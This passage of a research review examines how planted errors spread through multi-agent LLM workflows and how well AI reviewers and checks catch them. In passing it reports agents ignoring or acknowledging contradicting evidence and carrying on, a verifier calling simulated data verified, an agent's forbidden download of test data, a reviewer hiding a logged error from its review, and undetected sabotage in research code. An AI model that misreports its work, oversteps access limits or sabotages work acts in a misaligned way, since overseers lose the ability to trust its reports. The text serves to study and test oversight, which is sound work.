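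In that work, three agents planned a trip for two travellers. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and the hotel, and an advisor covered weather and dining. Six facts had known correct values: the destination, arrival airport, dates, budget, weather and length of the trip. Rodrigues planted three errors. The booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination and its airport, and required it to report both in every update. The advisor had the weather for the wrong month. The planner's notes listed only part of the trip, although its instructions gave the correct length.

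Rodrigues tested whether the agents made more errors when they could read one another's work. In some trials they exchanged no messages, and in others each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge model flagged every fact that an agent's output contradicted. With agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with full sharing. Rodrigues took this to mean that the booking agent's error was spreading to its teammates. He had drawn the same conclusion in a June 2026 preprint, from earlier runs that he can no longer re-score because he saved only the judge's summaries.

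A judge asked to look for any contradiction will flag agents that warn about an error as well as agents that believe it. Suppose the planner writes, "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." The judge will flag this message because it contains a wrong destination, even though the planner has noticed the error and is warning the other agents. Agents that read one another's messages have many more opportunities to write such warnings, so the score will rise when they share their work, even if none of them believes the false claim.

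Rodrigues had three judge models from three other companies label 1,832 saved outputs again under a stricter rule. For each fact, a judge chose one of four labels:

- asserted wrong, if the output stated or planned on a wrong value as its own
- attributed, if a wrong value appeared only as somebody else's claim or as one side of an open conflict
- asserted correct
- absent

An output counted as asserting the wrong value if it based any part of a plan on that value, even if it gave the right value elsewhere. A label was final if at least two judges chose it.

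| Share of facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents | No messages | Full sharing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: any contradiction | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
| New judges: wrong value asserted or attributed | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| New judges: wrong value only attributed | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| New judges: wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |

With the new judges' labels, counting every mention of a wrong value reproduced most of the original increase, but the increase disappeared when only assertions were counted. Assertions fell slightly, though the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so the decrease could be chance. Of the 50 outputs in which the planner or the advisor had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave only the correct destination. Rodrigues withdrew the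 contamination claim.

He had fixed his analysis plan before the first call to the new judges and had expected sharing to raise assertions by 7 or 8 points, so he is less likely to have chosen the new rule to get this result. But no human has checked the labels yet, and only ten trials had full sharing. Agents running on a Llama model did adopt the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs.

Further trials in November 2026, with 40 in each condition and Claude models as judges, did not settle whether sharing slightly increases or decreases the agents' own errors. Sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points if two judges had to agree that an output asserted the error, and raised it by 1.6 points if one judge was enough. Both changes are far smaller than the original 26.5 points, and mentions of wrong values rose under either rule. The agents' instructions told them to point out discrepancies,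 which might have produced the warnings, but mentions still rose when Rodrigues removed those instructions.

Rodrigues planted no errors in the clean trials, but the booking agent's history still named the wrong airport. In those trials, the new judges found that agents asserted an error for only 0.5% of facts but attributed a wrong value to another source for 12.4%. An auditor who counted every mention of a wrong value would have blamed the agents for something left over from the set-up.

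A judge that only counts mentions of a planted flaw would record "flagged" as "passed on". It would give its worst scores to groups whose agents openly dispute one another's claims, and better scores to groups that silently correct an error or never discuss it. The judge in the experiment with fabricated files, described at the start, avoided this by counting a claim as adopted only if the report presented it as true. In fuzzy research, it is harder to tell whether a claim has been adopted. For example, "Smith finds that the model is honest" only attributes the claim to Smith, but if the rest of the report relies on it, the writer has in effect adopted it.

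### Noticing a flaw without correcting it

The booking agent still asserted the wrong destination in most of its outputs, 96% without messages and 80% when its teammates could see the error and comment on it. Its instructions told it to keep reporting that destination, so this isn't good evidence of how a freer agent would respond to criticism. But an audit should still record noticing and correcting separately, because the teammates noticed the error almost every time and it usually stayed in the booking agent's work.

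Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, November 2026) looked for this gap in natural errors by examining 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research, and some involved programming. For each run, they identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then checked whether anything in the record contradicted it and what the agents did.

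In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The flag usually came from the agent that had made the error or the agent coordinating the work, and it came from another agent in only three runs. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed uncertainty but nobody followed it up. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the fault completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so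 the problem returned in a different form.

The finding that no response removed the fault follows largely from how Wang and colleagues chose the faults, so it doesn't show that groups of agents can't fix the errors they notice. The sample holds only failed runs, and a run in which an agent finds and removes a fault will often succeed and be left out. Even within the failed runs, a fault that the agents fully repaired would not have qualified, because Wang and colleagues were looking for the one that led to the failure. In 11 runs they placed the fault later than the step that earlier human annotators had blamed, mostly because the agents had gone on to repair that earlier error.

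The other results are more informative, especially those on unused evidence and on new plans that preserved old beliefs. However, they depend on annotations by Claude, also a language model, one instance of which read each run and filled in a record with 38 fields. Wang and colleagues have no figure for how often a human would agree with these records. In the 88 runs where they could compare Claude's location for the fault with earlier human labels, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time, although the human labels answered a slightly different question. The runs were also not a random sample of the collections.

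Results were more favourable in Huang and colleagues' larger collection, which includes successful runs. Excluding trivial cases, agents corrected or worked around 72% of the local errors and carried 28% forward unresolved. But these figures are biased in the opposite direction, towards recovery, because the study deliberately looked for errors that did not decide the outcome. In both studies, whether an error counted depended partly on what happened to it afterwards.

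An auditor who plants the errors avoids this problem, because the seed enters the sample before anyone knows how the run will end. In an invented example of 100 seeded runs, agents flag the seed in 60 and remove it in 25 of those, and it disappears without a flag in another 10. The catch rate is at least 60%, and higher if any of those last 10 were deliberate corrections, but the seed is still present at the end of 65 runs.

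Even after the reviewer corrects the tutoring report, the seed may remain in the analyst's notes, and the next report based on those notes may repeat the false rise. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which describes experiments with single falsehoods planted in groups of agents, concludes that detecting a falsehood does not reliably stop it from spreading unless the system also isolates the affected messages or returns to an earlier state. The auditor should therefore check every document that later agents can read, including notes and summaries that never reach the final report.

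## How often do AI reviewers find flaws planted in papers and research records?

In the tutoring example, the reviewer agent is the last to read the report before anyone uses it, so only the reviewer can stop a flaw that the other agents let through. This check is also the easiest part of a workflow to test.

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, automated reviewers caught between about 1% and 100% of the planted errors. Some of that variation comes from differences in model quality, and the rest from which errors the experimenters planted, what they told the reviewer to do, and which records they let it consult.

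### Errors that break a paper's main claims

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. To plant errors that matter, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately list each paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrite one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The new text had to fit its surroundings, and a reader had to be able to detect the error from the paper alone.

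The model that wrote these errors first discarded those it rated too easy. A fresh copy of the same model then searched each altered paper, having been told that it contained a planted error, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 survived this filtering. Keeping one error per paper from each model left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Human annotators checked a sample of 59 errors from each model and accepted 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's as genuine. The rejected ones restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had.

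Xi and colleagues then told five models, all from 2025, to look for errors and return up to ten passages each, with the most serious first. They counted a catch if either a word-by-word comparison or a judge model matched any of a model's passages to text affected by the planted error.

| Model | Caught with first passage | Within three | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
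| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Part of the gap in the last column comes from how many passages each model listed. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages and Gemini four. There were no clean copies, so nobody knows how many of GPT-5's other passages were false alarms and how many pointed to flaws that weren't planted. The scoring was also generous, since a model could get credit for pointing to the right passage even if it misidentified the flaw.

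However, the filtering made the test much harder than a random sample of errors would have been, because the 39% applies only to errors that a capable model had already missed once. GPT-5 later caught 31% of the errors it had written and then missed during filtering. More lenient scoring the second time explains some of this, but a model's reviews of the same paper also vary, so one review that finds no error is weak evidence that the paper is sound.

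### Four kinds of error at three severities

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested newer models on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The experimenters made one clean version of each paper and three with four errors apiece, for a total of 357 planted errors. A language model wrote the errors, which covered four types at three levels of severity.

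The table below gives an example of each combination. The percentages are average catch rates, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. They leave out two small open-source reviewers that caught almost nothing.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A value quoted from another study is slightly off: 9% / 22% | A condition on the cited result disappears: 13% / 31% | The cited conclusion is reversed: 24% / 52% |
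| Numbers | Abstract and text differ in the second decimal: 54% / 57% | A "200 times" speed-up takes 13 hours down to 6 minutes: 59% / 70% | Two shares of a whole add up to 115%: 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign: 47% / 55% | A sum becomes a product: 40% / 59% | A formula contradicts a standard result: 59% / 64% |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect": 54% / 71% | The text cites checks that the paper never reports: 41% / 45% | The abstract contradicts the text: 69% / 81% |

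In the bottom row, the reviewers were better at finding typos than at noticing invented evidence or a mismatch between methods and results, although the experimenters had ranked the typos as more subtle. A reviewer can spot a typo by reading one sentence, but has to go through the rest of the paper to find out that the "preliminary checks" in a methods section appear nowhere else.

Some of the subtlest planted errors may hardly be flaws at all. An automatic check tested whether each edit was in the right form and whether the paper still compiled, but not whether the new text was wrong. In one published example, the planted error consists of deleting "Schechter-like" from "Schechter-like parametric model". The sentence becomes vaguer but remains true, so it seems harsh to count it as a miss when a reviewer passes over it.

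Three judge models from different companies decided by majority vote whether a review had caught each error. One of the experimenters judged 132 of the same cases, all for a single paper, without seeing the models' decisions, and reached the same decision in 127. In the other five, the models counted the error as caught and the experimenter did not, so the published rates may be a little high.

The next table compares five of the twelve systems, again with astrophysics first. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, could open files and run programs. Skepthical, the experimenters' own reviewer, uses models from three companies. Separate groups of agents check citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems, and some verify their findings with code or computer algebra. The other systems received Skepthical's operating instructions as one long prompt.

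| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% / 58% | 79% / 84% | 55% / 78% | 58% / 69% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% / 27% | 58% / 58% | 45% / 62% | 36% / 58% | 37% / 51% |

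With only 15 papers per field, the overall rates are uncertain by 5 to 9 percentage points either way, and the rates for single error types often by more than 10. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics also depends on the comparison. With a much shorter prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of the machine-learning errors, which is statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's rates.

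All five systems did worst on citation errors, but they didn't necessarily miss the same ones. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical caught a particular citation or numerical error was almost uncorrelated with whether Claude Code caught it (the correlation was about 0.04). If their catches were fully independent, running both would find about 61% of the citation errors and 98% of the numerical ones. A second reviewer seems to help more when it works differently from the first, but whoever reads the two reviews also gets both sets of false alarms.

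The experimenters measured false alarms as the share of a reviewer's objections to the clean copies that were clearly false. For the systems in the table, this share was 3% to 6% in astrophysics and 4% to 23% in machine learning. A reviewer can have a low false-alarm rate and still raise many objections to clean papers. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three counted as false. The rest were genuine problems or too ambiguous to call.

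These verdicts are less certain than those on the planted errors because there was no answer key to check them against. The judge models agreed only moderately on general objections (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for planted errors), and no human checked the results. The experimenters also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to verify every system's mathematical objections, including Skepthical's, which may have biased the results in its favor. Mathematical objections were the least reliable kind. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

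### Opening the cited papers

A reviewer who has only the manuscript can check its arithmetic but not what another study found, so Skepthical downloads the cited papers. One agent selects up to ten important statements that rely on a reference, and later up to three more that look suspicious. Another agent compares each statement with the cited paper and is instructed to rely on nothing else.

In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors, while none of the other eleven systems caught more than 27%. Claude Code also had access to the archive that hosts the cited papers but, according to its logs, never looked them up. Skepthical's advantage therefore came from making the look-up compulsory.

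In machine learning the advantage disappeared, mostly because the other systems improved. The experimenters had Claude sort the planted citation errors by what a reviewer would need to know to catch them. A reader familiar with the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, for example because a famous method was credited to the wrong source, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. This difference accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. The rest probably came from the models knowing machine-learning papers better, since they also caught more of the errors that seemed to require checking the source.

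The astrophysics result is probably the better guide for a multi-agent workflow, because when a writer agent cites notes that a literature agent has just produced, no reviewer can know their contents from its training data. Even when look-ups were compulsory, Skepthical missed about half the errors, mainly because it never selected the altered statement for checking. A long report can easily contain more than thirteen claims that rest on someone else's work.

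### Asking for a review and asking for errors

Xi and colleagues told their models to search for errors. A reviewer agent in a real workflow may get a much vaguer request, such as to review the draft. To see how much this matters, the experimenters in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave the same models three different prompts. The first was a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report. The second was a checklist of 471 words that named four things to examine: citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency. The third was the long set of instructions from Skepthical. These are the overall catch rates, with astrophysics first:

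| System | Ordinary review | Short checklist | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% / 64% | 69% / 76% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% / 44% | 53% / 66% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% / 11% | 21% / 49% | 37% / 51% |
| Claude Code | 29% / 34% | 53% / 67% | 61% / 73% |

Giving a reviewer tools does not guarantee that it will use them. Claude Code had the same tools throughout, but when asked for an ordinary review of the astrophysics papers, it read each one and replied without running any scripts. It did worse this way than a plain call to the same model. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check figures and formulas.

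The short checklist produced most of the improvement, but in astrophysics it also led to many more false objections. False objections made up 17% to 27% of all objections from these systems with the checklist, compared with 1% to 9% with the ordinary request and 3% to 6% with the long instructions.

The checklist named exactly the four types of error that the experimenters had planted, so results obtained with it measure how well a reviewer finds errors it has been told to expect. In a real project nobody can supply such a list, least of all for mistakes that no human researcher would think of making. To estimate how a workflow performs in normal use, an auditor should give the reviewer its usual prompt.

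A much smaller change to the prompt can also affect how many flaws AI reviewers find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Most were contradictions, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results. The evidence against each altered statement stayed in the manuscript, so a careful reader could find the error. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

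The two models in this study caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's statements. In ordinary reviews, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Giving the models the figures along with the text lowered the catch rate. When they had only the text, half of their reviews still described figures.

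The models were also poor at grading. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted papers 6.8. The models, reading the text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. If a workflow sent reports back for revision only when they scored below 6, these models would hardly ever send one back. Both are older open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run them, and their scores shouldn't be taken as typical of the best systems in late 2026.

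Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych built a dataset to test whether ordinary AI reviews detect faulty reasoning. They altered the logic of research papers, asked for reviews, and used a text classifier to check whether the reviews now focused more on soundness. Xi and colleagues point out that this method doesn't show whether a reviewer has located the error.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used the dataset more directly, testing AI reviewers on 115 of its papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. An error counted as caught only if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The paper's own reviewer, also called ProReviewer, caught 27% of the errors. The best competitor, which ran on a model about fifty times larger, caught 21%, and the worst caught 2%.

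ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and observations. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, updates these labels as it reads, and uses the log to decide where to look next. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite a log entry. This makes it more likely to compare a claim in the introduction with the table that contradicts it. Even so, it missed nearly three in four errors, often because it overlooked inconsistent numbers or got the direction of cause and effect wrong.

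In some cases, ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review, so someone who read only the review would conclude that it had missed the error. Training may have contributed to this, because Fang and colleagues rewarded the model for valid actions, complete and detailed reviews, and scores close to those of human reviewers, but not for finding errors.

The 27% can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 39% on FLAWS because the papers, errors and models all differ. Experiments that changed only the prompt provide cleaner evidence. In those, telling the model to look for errors usually raised the catch rate, sometimes at least doubling it.

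### Access to the full research record

The reviewers described so far had a finished paper and, in Skepthical's case, the papers it cites. AI agents can also leave behind their code, intermediate results and notes, which let a reviewer compare what the report claims with what the agents did.

Queen and colleagues tested this with records from their research agent, DiscoveryAgent, and two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. All three had worked on the same task, sorting variable stars into types. From each system's results, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims and altered 25 to make the results look better than they were, repeating this with five different selections. They then asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify the false claims.

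They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught and the share of the claims it flagged that were actually false. A perfect score is 1. With DiscoveryAgent's records, the model scored 0.965, roughly what it would get by catching 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagging one true claim. It scored lower with the records of the other two systems. With the reports alone, it scored between 0.14 and 0.32.

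Those last scores are worse than they may look, because half the claims were false and an auditor that called every claim false would have scored 0.67. Without the records, the model must have missed most of the false claims, which is unsurprising because the only sign of tampering it could see was a somewhat better number.

The auditing mistakes on the other systems' records show why a record's organisation matters. One planted error raised a figure in the Kosmos report from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditing runs noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In the coding agent's report, the planted error was a deleted warning that the same data had been used to choose and evaluate the model. All three runs missed this omission, and omissions were also particularly hard to find in Litvak's test on psychology papers.

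In Queen and colleagues' test with eight human reviewers, described earlier, the four with an audit agent submitted 33 findings, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other four submitted 21 findings, of which one matched. The experimenters do not report how many of the 39 unmatched findings were natural flaws and how many were false alarms, so the test is a much better measure of how many planted errors reviewers caught than of how often their findings were correct.

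In both tests, Queen and colleagues altered only the report, so the record always stayed accurate. A flaw that enters earlier, like the false rise in the tutoring example, will also be in the record, and reviewers could find it only by checking the original study. Records do help with some flaws that nobody planted. For example, an audit agent traced DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download of test data to the round in which it happened.

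Deliberately hidden flaws are even harder to find. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2026 that neither language models nor people assisted by them reliably caught sabotage in research code.

In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) use an ordinary program, ARATest, for part of the reviewer's job. Suppose a paper claims that one measure predicts accuracy better than another on four named datasets. A research agent first writes this claim in a form a computer can test, specifying the two measures, the four datasets and the comparison. ARATest then reads the paper's table and checks whether the comparison holds on all four datasets. If the table includes a fifth dataset with the opposite result, ARATest doesn't count it as a contradiction, because the claim doesn't cover that dataset.

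He and colleagues planted 553 faults in the tables behind such claims. ARATest caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. Given the same evidence, a judge model without a calculator caught 342 faults (62%), and one with a calculator caught 319 (58%). Both judges took nine to ten times as long per check as ARATest.

A perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the program was built to detect faults that change the outcome of a comparison, and recalculating the comparison will reveal any such fault. With only 19 controls, zero false alarms is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. On material without planted faults, ARATest reported that eight claims contradicted their evidence. Two of these were real errors in published papers, but four came from mistakes made when converting the papers into structured records.

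The larger limitation is that the program could test few claims. Of 243 claims in 33 research records, only 54 (22%) could be put in a suitable form and linked to evidence, even though He and colleagues had designed their set of tests around these same claims. Most of the others need a different kind of check. If faults were spread evenly over all 243 claims, even a flawless checker of this kind would catch only about one in five. However, it could do the arithmetic in place of a language model, and do it the same way every time.

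### Errors that contradict nothing

Almost every flaw in these experiments contradicts something the reviewer could in principle look up in a table, a cited paper, a log file or another paragraph. The researchers usually required this. Xi and colleagues wanted errors that a reader could detect from the text alone, and Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in place. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* explicitly excludes missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and interpretation, because they generally have no clear right answer.

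A few of the planted errors do involve judgement. One astrophysics paper studied how turbulence in a disc of gas affects a particular kind of orbiting object. The planted sentence extended the paper's conclusion to every class of orbiting object in any disc, whatever the source of the turbulence. The experimenters made this overgeneralisation so sweeping that no astrophysicist would defend it, and classed it as blatant, but errors of judgement in real research are rarely this obvious.

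The ten honesty evaluations discussed earlier are a better example of what is missing, because they all rely on one method. GPT-5.5's 91% on numerical errors doesn't show how often it would notice that dependence, since a reviewer could recalculate every table, open every cited paper and rerun every script without finding a contradiction.

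## What happens to a planted error as agents pass work to one another?

In the tutoring example, the planted flaw starts as one line in a summary, and anyone who opens the original study can see that it is wrong. Once the analyst averages the false rise with nine other results, a reader would have to undo the calculation to find it. The writer then turns the average into "consistent gains", so the reviewer has no number to check and sees only a sentence that agrees with the analyst's notes.

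Several things can make an error harder to catch or correct as agents pass it on. Agents may repeat a claim without recording its source, so later agents don't know which study to check. An agent that reads the same claim in messages from three others may treat it as confirmed three times, even if all three copied it from one summary. Summaries also tend to omit the figures and conditions that a checker would need. Once later work rests on a claim, correcting it means redoing that work, which may make agents less likely to reopen the question.

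Hand-overs can also remove errors. The next agent may recheck the claim or go back to the source, or it may notice that two other agents disagree and find out why. In some experiments up to late 2026, a single false statement spread to every agent, while in another the agents' answers contained fewer unsupported claims after each hand-over.

### From a raw number to an approved conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed planted errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent copied figures from company filings, an analyst calculated growth rates and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer couldn't consult the filings.

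A program changed two or three numbers per question immediately after the researcher's step, planting 346 errors across 140 questions. It moved dollar amounts up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In Singh and Pawar's illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold goes from the true $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an increase of 8.3%, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

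GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, flagged 72% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60% in the analyst's, 53% in the writer's and 51% in the reviewer's. Part of this decline may have occurred because an auditor can't flag a wrong figure that the writer has left out. In a later experiment with no checks between agents, 39% of the wrong figures no longer appeared in the final report.

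That later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and added a "gate" at each hand-over. The gate was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with reference values and reported any wrong ones to the next agent.

| Hand-over | Planted errors caught | Planted errors that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

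Singh and Pawar multiply the escape probabilities of the three gates to predict that about 10.6% of errors survive all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106). Out of 1,000 planted errors, 246 would pass the first gate, 119 would also pass the second, and 106 would pass all three. The final reports contained 16.2% of the errors. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that changed format along the way, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the gates failed to match.

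However, the multiplication is valid only if an error that has escaped one gate is as likely as any other to be caught by the next. That was far from true in the same experiment, where the first gate caught 261 errors and all three together caught 266. Of the 85 errors that escaped the first gate, 80 also escaped the other two. Those 80 were 23.1% of all the errors, instead of the predicted 10.6%. All three gates ran the same kind of check, so a number that the first couldn't match usually got past the others too. An auditor who multiplies the miss rates of several similar reviewers will likewise underestimate how many errors escape.

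The 89.3% is also easy to misread because each percentage in the table is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. Only about a quarter of the wrong figures were still there when the third gate ran. The gates caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the wrong figures still present when each ran. The writer's prose was still the hardest to check, but the catch rate fell much less steeply than the published escape probabilities suggest.

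With the gates, the share of planted errors in the final reports fell from 60.7% to 16.2%. A single check after the last agent reduced it only to 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the design allowed no corrections after that last check, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. A workflow that sent the report back for revision might have removed many more errors.

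Even the early gates often failed to restore the right number. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent dropped the false figure without putting in the correct one. The gates also had an answer key, which no agent would have in real research. The argument for checking early doesn't depend on that key, because after the analyst's calculation a checker has to work out which number to compare with which source, instead of just comparing the two.

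### Repetition and the shape of the group

An agent in a chain receives a claim once, but in other workflows it may receive the same claim from several colleagues. *From Spark to Fire* models each message as a separate chance for the agent to adopt the claim. If one message has a 30% chance of persuading an agent, messages from three colleagues have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). The formula treats the messages as independent, but all three colleagues may have copied the same faulty summary. In that case, repetition more than doubles the chance of adoption without adding evidence. The model closely matched the measured spread of a falsehood in several kinds of group. The agents therefore behaved much as if they took repetition for corroboration, though this doesn't prove that they did.

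The experimenters planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions in six widely used frameworks, which are software packages for connecting agents. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the statement, even when some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In chains, the statement spread one agent at a time. In stars, where a central agent coordinates several workers, it spread to the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it. Where all the agents read all the messages, it reached nearly everyone within three steps.

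These agents had good reason to believe the notice, since it came with their group's own instructions and probably contradicted nothing they knew. False claims that the experimenters inserted into the messages without disguise spread much less. They reached the final result in at most 12% of tasks for 17 of the 18 combinations of framework and task type, and in 47% for the other. Claims disguised to look credible reached it far more often. The 100% spread is therefore evidence about well-placed, plausible falsehoods, and a typical slip by one agent would probably spread much less.

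How far a seed spreads can depend as much on where it starts as on what it contains. In the two star frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the falsehood started with the central agent. When it started with a worker, the rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other, because a worker's error spreads only if the central agent accepts it. An auditor who planted seeds only in the workers' material could conclude that the group was robust, even though one mistake by the central agent would mislead the whole group.

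The same model gives a rough condition for an error to spread at first:

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent accepts the error from one message, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected, and is the spectral radius of the matrix A, which records who reads whom. For four agents who all read one another, ρ(A) is 3. For a star of four, in which the centre and the workers read each other, it is about 1.7. If β is 10% and δ is 20%, the error grows in the first group, where βρ(A) is 0.3, and dies out in the star, where βρ(A) is about 0.17. The condition doesn't predict spread in a one-way chain, where ρ(A) is 0 even though an error can travel the whole length.

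*From Spark to Fire* also tries to measure how much harder an error becomes to correct over time, by counting the rounds of contaminated work that built up before a correction arrived. The average was 1.0 round when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This shows that a late correction has more to undo, but it doesn't show that agents resist being corrected. There is more direct evidence of resistance in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, where some agents acknowledged evidence against an error and carried on anyway.

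Jen-Tse Huang and colleagues planted mistakes in agents' responses in six multi-agent systems working on four tasks (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, 2024; presented at ICML 2025). Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, where one agent passes work to others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two group structures they tested.

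This result is compatible with the fragility of star networks, which also have one agent in charge, if a coordinator filters out many of its subordinates' mistakes while nobody filters the coordinator's own. A hierarchy would then be resilient to most single errors but very vulnerable to the few its coordinator makes.

Huang's group also tried two remedies. One let each agent challenge what the others had written, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the best case, these recovered 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors, which shows that a group can undo most of the damage when an agent is assigned to check for errors and can correct the ones it finds.

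### One misled agent or a misled group

Yu and colleagues tested whether measurements of single agents can predict how a whole group will respond to an error. Using paired runs, they had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how far a planted error changed each agent's input and output. From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent reacts to a change in what it reads. Their model, REPA, then adds up the effects along every route from the planted error to the final answer:

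y = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MBz

The planted change is z, and y is the predicted change in the final answer. B maps z to the agents that receive it, and M converts it into a change in what they write. Each multiplication by W carries the change across one more hand-over, up to L, the number of hand-overs on the longest route. The identity matrix I covers the case of no hand-over, and C picks out the final answer. All the capital letters except L are matrices because the model covers several agents and four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations.

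A simplified version of the tutoring workflow, with invented numbers, shows how an error's effect depends on the routes it can take to the report. Suppose the false summary changes the literature agent's notes by 0.4, and every later agent passes on half of any change in what it reads. The analyst's notes then change by 0.2. If the writer reads only the analyst's notes, the report changes by 0.1. If the writer also reads the literature notes, that adds another 0.2, and the report changes by 0.3. The extra route triples the effect, even though each agent still passes on half of any change.

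Yu and colleagues tested the REPA model on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, using six kinds of workflow and three Qwen models. REPA's ranking of conditions from least to most affected had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for the best of the simpler methods, which predicted the final change directly from the planted one. REPA predicted the size of the effects less accurately. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. An auditor could use such a model to decide where to plant errors or add checks, but would still have to run the workflow to find out how much harm an error does.

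The same experiments compared an error in the input that all agents share with an error given to a single agent. The shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the single-agent error lowered it by only about 2 to 4. In one group, whose agents freely exchanged messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when every agent received the error.

Simple voting would produce such a gap. Suppose three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time, or 30% of the time after reading a false passage. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time when no agent has read the passage, 74% when one has, and 22% when all three have. The group can tolerate one misled agent because the other two can outvote it, even if no agent detects the error.

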